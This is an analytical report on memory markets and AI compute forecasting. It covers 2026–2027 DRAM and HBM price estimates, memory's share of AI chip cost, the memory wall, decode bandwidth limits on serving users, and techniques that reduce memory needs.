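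With a fixed number of wafers, raising HBM's share from 2% to 20% leaves 18% fewer for conventional DRAM. Total output in gigabytes falls by about 12%, because an HBM wafer yields only a third as much memory. Demand for conventional memory was rising, which made these losses harder to manage than they would have been with flat demand. Cloud companies were buying more ordinary servers to run AI agents, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), while shortages of components and of packaging and testing capacity also held back supply.

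Published figures for the 2026 rise in DRAM contract prices differ widely. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) cites media reports, collected by TrendForce, of increases of about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. Together these would triple the price in nine months. TrendForce's own estimates for conventional DRAM are much lower, at 13% to 18% for the third quarter and 10% to 15% for the fourth.

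Global DRAM revenue, which rose 24.5% in the third quarter to $192.6 billion, provides a rough check on the price estimates. If the average price had risen 40%, manufacturers would have shipped about 11% fewer bits. TrendForce estimated that the average price including HBM rose 8% to 13%, which implies 10% to 15% more bits. The 40% figure may describe particular products, such as server modules. TrendForce's range is the safer estimate for the whole market.

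The plaintiffs cite an even larger increase of 697% over 18 months, to almost eight times the starting price. TrendForce relays a similar percentage, but over four years. A forecaster should not use either figure as a market average without knowing which product and dates it covers.

By the third quarter, North American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements and then ordered additional server modules. Evertiq reports that price ceilings in such agreements cover nearly half of the volume customers buy. The ceilings slow the rise in average contract prices, and buyers without an agreement can pay much more than the average. The agreements also complicate the lawsuit's claim that suppliers refused such deals, although the refusals may have come earlier.

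### Forecasts for 2027 and after

TrendForce expects prices to keep rising more slowly through 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives its quarterly ranges:

| Quarter of 2027 | Forecast rise |
|---|---|
| First | 5% to 10% |
| Second | 3% to 8% |
| Third | 0% to 5% |
| Fourth | 0% to 5% |

Multiplying the quarterly increases gives a rise from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 of about 8% using the low ends (1.05 × 1.03), 31% using the high ends (1.10 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05), and 19% using the midpoints. Prices rose throughout 2026, so the average price for 2027 would be higher than the 2026 average even if the increases stopped in January 2027.

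Counterpoint, another research firm, expects smaller price increases early in the year and stable prices from around midyear. Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (DIGITIMES, 2026) cites industry sources who expect deliveries from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over two to three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's expectation that total shipments will grow, unless Han's sources mean the memory left over for customers without long-term agreements.

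New factories will not add much supply before 2028. Under plans the companies announced in late 2025, Micron's new Idaho factory would produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and Samsung's next production line at Pyeongtaek would start operating in 2028. Both would take longer to reach full output. EconoTimes reports that most of China's planned new capacity should become available within two years, which could lower contract prices by late 2028.

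### A large cycle or a lasting change?

Much of 2026 looks like an ordinary boom on a larger scale. Profits are high, manufacturers are all planning new factories, and price rises are slowing. PC makers are buying early because they expect a shortage in 2027, much as customers did during the pandemic. Such orders make demand look higher than it is, and they disappear once buyers stop worrying about supply.

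The argument for a lasting change is that HBM uses a lot of wafers, density is growing slowly, and three manufacturers are cautious about expanding because they saw what happened to the companies that overbuilt. SemiAnalysis expected in February 2026 that this boom would be bigger and longer than earlier ones, and so far that looks right. But permanently high demand does not by itself keep prices high. Once manufacturers have built enough factories to meet it, competition should push the price back towards cost. Prices stay up only if demand keeps growing faster than capacity, or if the manufacturers keep capacity scarce.

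The better default is therefore to assume that the price rise is part of a large cycle and will reverse, more likely in 2028 or later than in 2027. Prices may not fall back to their early 2023 level, though, because many spot prices then were below cost.

### Comparing like with like

Measuring the trend from one peak to another, or from one trough to another, keeps the price cycle from distorting it. The table reports both rates for the DigiPen list, with the Tom's Hardware price for DDR5 as the last peak. Prices are nominal, but the rates are adjusted for inflation.

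| Comparison | From | To | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak to peak | $30, mid-2010 | $12.50, April 2018 | 12% |
| Peak to peak | $12.50, April 2018 | $11.84, 2026 | 4% |
| Trough to trough | $20, 2008 | $4.25, May 2012 | roughly a third |
| Trough to trough | $4.25, May 2012 | $3.15, September 2022 | 5% |

Mixing the two gives almost any answer. From the 2012 trough to 2026, for instance, the price rose about 5% a year.

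Price troughs reflect technological progress better than peaks do, because in a glut manufacturers sell at close to their running costs. Judged by the troughs, prices kept falling at the old pace until 2012, two years after the slowdown is usually said to begin. Peaks are more useful for budgeting, since they show what buyers pay when memory is scarce. Fits from 2010 to 2023 give a decline of about 10% a year, which is probably somewhat too fast because they begin at a peak and end in a trough.

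The 4% annual fall between the latest two peaks is provisional, because prices may not have peaked yet. If retail prices rise another 30% by the end of 2027, the average annual fall since 2018 will be only about 1%.

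## Putting memory price and bandwidth into an AI compute forecast

The declines measured so far are for conventional DRAM, but AI chips use HBM. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, or about 16% a year. By contrast, DDR4's price per gigabyte fell 46% from 2022 to 2025, and its price per unit of bandwidth fell 55%. The HBM figures come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the 2025 value was probably a forecast.

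### What HBM costs

HBM is expensive to make largely because stacking adds manufacturing steps and small failure rates compound across the layers. If each layer has a 97.6% chance of coming out right, only 75% of 12-layer stacks work (0.976^12), which adds a third to the cost of each good stack. At 16 layers, 68% would work. The blog post *What Comes After HBM* (Morehead, 2026) gives 75% as the low end of actual yields for 12-layer HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Some good stacks are lost later, because a failure while joining the memory to the processor can ruin both.

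In 2026, however, HBM did not sell for much more than other DRAM. TrendForce put its average price at $1.67 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*), or about $13 per gigabyte. That was 13% above the cheapest retail DDR5 and about half the August contract price of DDR4. Because HBM takes much more wafer capacity per gigabyte, manufacturers earned much less per wafer from HBM than from DDR4.

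That helps explain why HBM prices should rise steeply in 2027. Suppliers and buyers were negotiating the 2027 prices in October 2026, when conventional DRAM was already very expensive. An analyst quoted in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) argues that HBM has to be as profitable as conventional memory because the two compete for the same capacity. HBM4 also costs more to make than earlier generations, according to *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026).

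The table converts TrendForce's figures into the cost of 288 GB, the amount of HBM in Nvidia's B300 chip. The HBM3E row comes from its September forecast and the others from November.

| Type and year | Per gigabit | Per gigabyte | 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All HBM, 2026 | $1.67 | $13 | $3,800 |
| HBM4, 2026 | at least $2.05 | at least $16 | at least $4,700 |
| HBM3E, 2027 | $2.30 to $2.50 | $18 to $20 | $5,300 to $5,800 |
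| All HBM, 2027 | $3.70 | $30 | $8,500 |
| HBM4, 2027 | $3 to $5.50 | $24 to $44 | $6,900 to $12,700 |

The HBM4 range is wide partly because suppliers charge different prices. The analyst quoted by 권 put Samsung's HBM4 contracts at about $4 to the high $4s per gigabit, and some of SK Hynix's volume in the low $3s. A forecaster who doesn't know the supplier should use the whole range.

### Memory's share of chip cost

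Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates total spending on components for the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It estimates the cost of each chip's memory, logic dies (the processor itself), packaging and other parts, then multiplies by the number of chips made. Total spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

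Memory's share of that spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's ranges for these shares are 48% to 56% and 60% to 67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain. They widen to 42% to 62% and 54% to 73% if memory is at one extreme of its cost range and every other component is at the opposite extreme. The wider ranges overlap, but an error in Epoch's cost estimates would probably shift both shares in the same direction, so the rise is more certain than either share.

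If memory's share is s, its price changes by a fraction m and the cost of everything else changes by a fraction o, then total component cost changes by

s·m + (1 − s)·o.

If memory makes up 63% of total cost and its price stays flat, a 30% drop in the price of the other parts lowers the total by only 11% (0.37 × 30%). If memory doubles in price and the other parts stay the same, the total rises 63%. If both changes happen at once, the total rises 52%, so a forecaster who extrapolates from cheaper logic alone would wrongly predict a fall.

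An AI chip's components cost much less than the chip sells for. Epoch AI estimates that the parts of an Nvidia H200 cost $3,480. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, puts the cost of owning one at $40,000, including its share of the server and networking. The difference includes Nvidia's profit as well as the other equipment.

TrendForce's prices imply that the memory for a chip with 288 GB of HBM4 will cost roughly $2,200 to $7,900 more in 2027 than in 2026. If Nvidia passed on only that increase, a chip that costs $50,000, including its share of the server, would cost 4% to 16% more. If Nvidia instead kept its percentage profit margin constant, the chip's price would rise by the same percentage as the cost of making it. Companies that design their own chips, such as Google, are more exposed to memory prices because they pay closer to the cost of the parts.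 This group is becoming more important, since TrendForce expects Google's share of HBM demand to grow from 22% to 31% in 2027.

### The memory wall

Price per gigabyte leaves out how fast the memory can deliver data. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem in their 1995 paper *Hitting the Memory Wall*. They considered a processor with a small, fast cache in front of its main memory. If a fraction p of its requests find their data in the cache, the average wait is

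t = p·t_cache + (1 − p)·t_memory.

Processor and cache speeds were improving much faster than DRAM speed, so the time spent accessing main memory would eventually dominate, however rarely the processor had to go there. Wulf and McKee were concerned with delay, whereas the main limit for language models is bandwidth. Amir Gholami and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). They found that over two decades, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew only 1.6-fold every two years.

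In Ma and Patterson's more recent comparison, the speed of Nvidia's chips at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Scientists use 64-bit arithmetic for simulations, but AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia added dedicated circuits for this lower-precision arithmetic in 2017, so the gap widened even more for AI.

The gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth has since widened much less. On Dean's figures, the B200 does 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100 and has 2.2 times the bandwidth, so a forecaster should not extrapolate the ratio of 80 to 17 into the late 2020s.

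### The limit on decode

During decode, when a language model produces its output one token at a time, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory at every step. Suppose the weights take up 100 GB, as they would for 100 billion parameters stored in one byte each. A chip with a bandwidth of 8 TB/s can read them at most 80 times a second:

8,000 GB/s ÷ 100 GB = 80 steps a second.

A single user therefore gets at most 80 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

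To use the chip better, operators serve many users in one batch. The chip reads the weights once per step and produces one token for each user. It also has to read each user's KV cache, the stored results of processing that user's earlier text. With n users, weights of W gigabytes, a cache of K gigabytes each and a bandwidth of B, the total output is

n·B / (W + n·K) tokens a second.

The table uses the same 100 GB of weights and 8 TB/s, with a 2 GB cache per user.

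| Users | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 GB | 78 | 78 |
| 10 | 120 GB | 67 | 670 |
| 46 | 192 GB | 42 | 1,900 |
| 94 | 288 GB | 28 | 2,600 |

A chip with 192 GB of memory, such as the B200, can serve at most 46 users at once. With 288 GB it could serve 94, but total output would rise by only 36%, because the chip would spend most of its time reading caches. Even with unlimited capacity, output could not exceed 4,000 tokens a second (B/K).

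Arithmetic sets a separate limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 200 billion in this example, so a processor that performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second could produce 12,500 tokens a second. Here, memory runs out long before the processor reaches that rate. If the caches were very small, arithmetic would become the limit at about 156 users.

Training and prefill, the phase in which a model reads the user's input, process many tokens at once, and their speed usually depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is therefore a reasonable measure for forecasting training runs, but it can badly overstate how many users the same chips can serve.

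### Memory as a cost

The simplest way to include memory in a forecast is to add its price to the cost of a chip. In April 2025, Dean projected that the cost of owning computing power equal to one H100 would fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027. As part of this forecast, Dean imagined an AI company's own chip for running models in 2027, with 17.8 TB of HBM4E and a manufacturing cost of about $400,000, most of it for memory. TrendForce now expects HBM4E to cost more than $5 per gigabit, or $40 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory alone would cost over $700,000.

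Estimates of memory's share of total spending need more care. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND flash, the memory used for storage, will together make up 47% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expects total capital spending to grow 50% in 2027. Spending on memory would then more than double, while spending on everything else would fall by 9%.

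That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's own forecast that AI chip shipments will grow 54% in the same year, since "everything else" includes processors, buildings and power equipment. The estimate also combines DRAM and flash, so it can't be used as DRAM's share. It is good evidence that memory is taking up more of the budget, but the 68% figure is too doubtful to use in a model.

### Memory as a cap on chips

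When HBM is scarce, its price matters less than the amount available. The number of AI chips that manufacturers can build is at most the HBM supply divided by the HBM per chip. An H100 has 80 GB and a B300 has 288 GB, so a given supply is enough for just over a quarter as many B300s as H100s.

Dean used such a cap. He assumed that HBM production lines would double their output each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because taller stacks are harder to make, to get growth of about 1.65-fold a year. He expected packaging to limit chip production to the same rate. With chips also improving 1.35-fold a year, he forecast that the total stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year.

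Epoch AI finds that the four big US chip designers used about 90% of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025, up from about 66% of an $18 billion market in 2024. Their HBM purchases grew about 2.7-fold while the market grew only 1.9-fold. US export controls helped them gain share by closing off most Chinese demand. They now have little share left to gain, so from 2026 on, the amount of HBM available for their chips can grow only about as fast as total output.

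By Sean's calculation, TrendForce expects Samsung and SK Hynix to increase their stacking capacity by 42% by the end of 2027, while capacity for packaging chips with their memory grows 83%, so memory is likely to remain the tighter limit. The 42% excludes Micron and any increase in bits per wafer, but it suggests that Dean's figure of 1.65-fold growth is optimistic for 2027.

A Stanford course page has a simpler model, in which compute supply grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. It lists growth of 45% a year for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, so supply grows 15% a year. Actual growth has been far higher, at an estimated 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The slowest-growing input limits growth only once it has run short. The model also needs growth rates for total supply, and the 28%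 for bandwidth looks more like the improvement in a single chip.

### Memory as a limit on serving

Total memory bandwidth is a better measure than total arithmetic for forecasting how many users or AI agents the world's chips can serve. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying each chip's quarterly shipments by its bandwidth. The hardest part was separating Nvidia's H100 from the H200, which has faster memory, because Nvidia reports their sales together. When Epoch AI varied its assumptions about which versions of each chip were sold, the growth rate stayed between 4.0-fold and 4.5-fold a year.

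These are shipped chips, some of which are idle, broken or training models. If all of that bandwidth served the example model at 46 users per 8 TB/s, it would produce about 17 billion tokens a second. This figure is illustrative, since a larger model or longer conversations would reduce it several-fold.

Bandwidth has grown faster than Emberson's 3.3-fold estimate for computing capacity, the reverse of what the memory wall would suggest. One reason is that chip designers added faster memory to existing processors, as Nvidia did with the H200. The two estimates may also count chips differently. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that bandwidth always lags arithmetic would have underestimated the growth in serving capacity since 2022. Even so, Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

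Dean also used bandwidth to forecast AI agents, and his worked example shows how much batching matters. His hypothetical 2027 chip has 720 TB/s of bandwidth and runs a model with 10 trillion parameters. With 440 users, each gets 45 tokens a second, for a total of about 20,000. Spreading the model over ten chips with only 10 users gives each user 1,350 tokens a second, but output per chip falls by a factor of about 15, to 1,350 tokens a second. A forecast of "AI workers" therefore has to specify their speed as well as their number.

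### How far developers can economise

The main objection to including memory price and bandwidth in a compute forecast is that developers will use less memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data read per step to a quarter. Developers can also shrink the KV cache by sharing it across parts of the model.

These savings are large, but forecasters may already have counted them. Dean assumed 4-bit storage and a tenfold reduction in the cache from sharing. Without these, the weights would take 20 TB and not fit on his chip, and each user's cache would be 1 TB instead of 25 GB. Adding a further saving for the same techniques would count them twice. The savings from lower precision are also limited, since going from 4 bits to 2 only halves the memory needed and makes accuracy much harder to maintain.

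So far, rising demand has outweighed the savings. The memory on Nvidia's leading chips grew 3.6-fold from the H100 to the B300. Ma and Patterson cite several sources of this demand: models that write out long reasoning before they answer, longer inputs, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token but must keep all of them in memory.

*내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that high prices are now leading chip designers to consider HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12. TrendForce expects the shorter stacks to overtake the taller ones in the second half of 2027. An 8-layer stack costs 10% to 20% more per gigabyte, because the cost of the base die is spread over less memory, but 20% to 27% less in total. It should have about the same bandwidth, because bandwidth depends on the number and speed of the stack's connections.

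In the decode example, shorter stacks would cut each chip's memory from 288 GB to 192 GB and its total output by 27%. The same number of DRAM dies would supply 50% more chips, so their combined output would rise by about 10%, but the operator would need 50% more processors to get it. Shorter stacks therefore raise the limit on the number of chips much more than the limit on serving.

High-bandwidth flash, a new kind of hardware that stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM, could save more. Ma and Patterson estimate roughly 512 GB per stack, against 48 GB for HBM4, with about the same read bandwidth. Flash is slow to start each read and wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights, which don't change while a model is running, but not KV caches. In the decode example, moving the weights to flash would leave room for 96 users on a 192 GB chip instead of 46. It would not make each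 user's tokens arrive faster unless the chip could read from flash and HBM at the same time.

Another option is to put processors closer to the memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that placing separate processor and memory dies close together could deliver 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt, and that putting processors inside the memory dies could deliver 5 to 10 times. The second design would require developers to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely exchange data. Stacking memory directly on a processor makes cooling harder, and Dean's 2027 chip already depends on such stacking for its very high bandwidth.

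Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid DRAM by building chips with large amounts of static RAM. Cerebras's WSE-3 has 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth but only 44 GB of memory, and both companies later had to add external DRAM as models grew. Ma and Patterson describe high-bandwidth flash and processing near memory as research directions, so a forecast for 2027 should give them little weight. It should include the savings from lower precision and shorter stacks, as long as it also allows for longer conversations and larger models.
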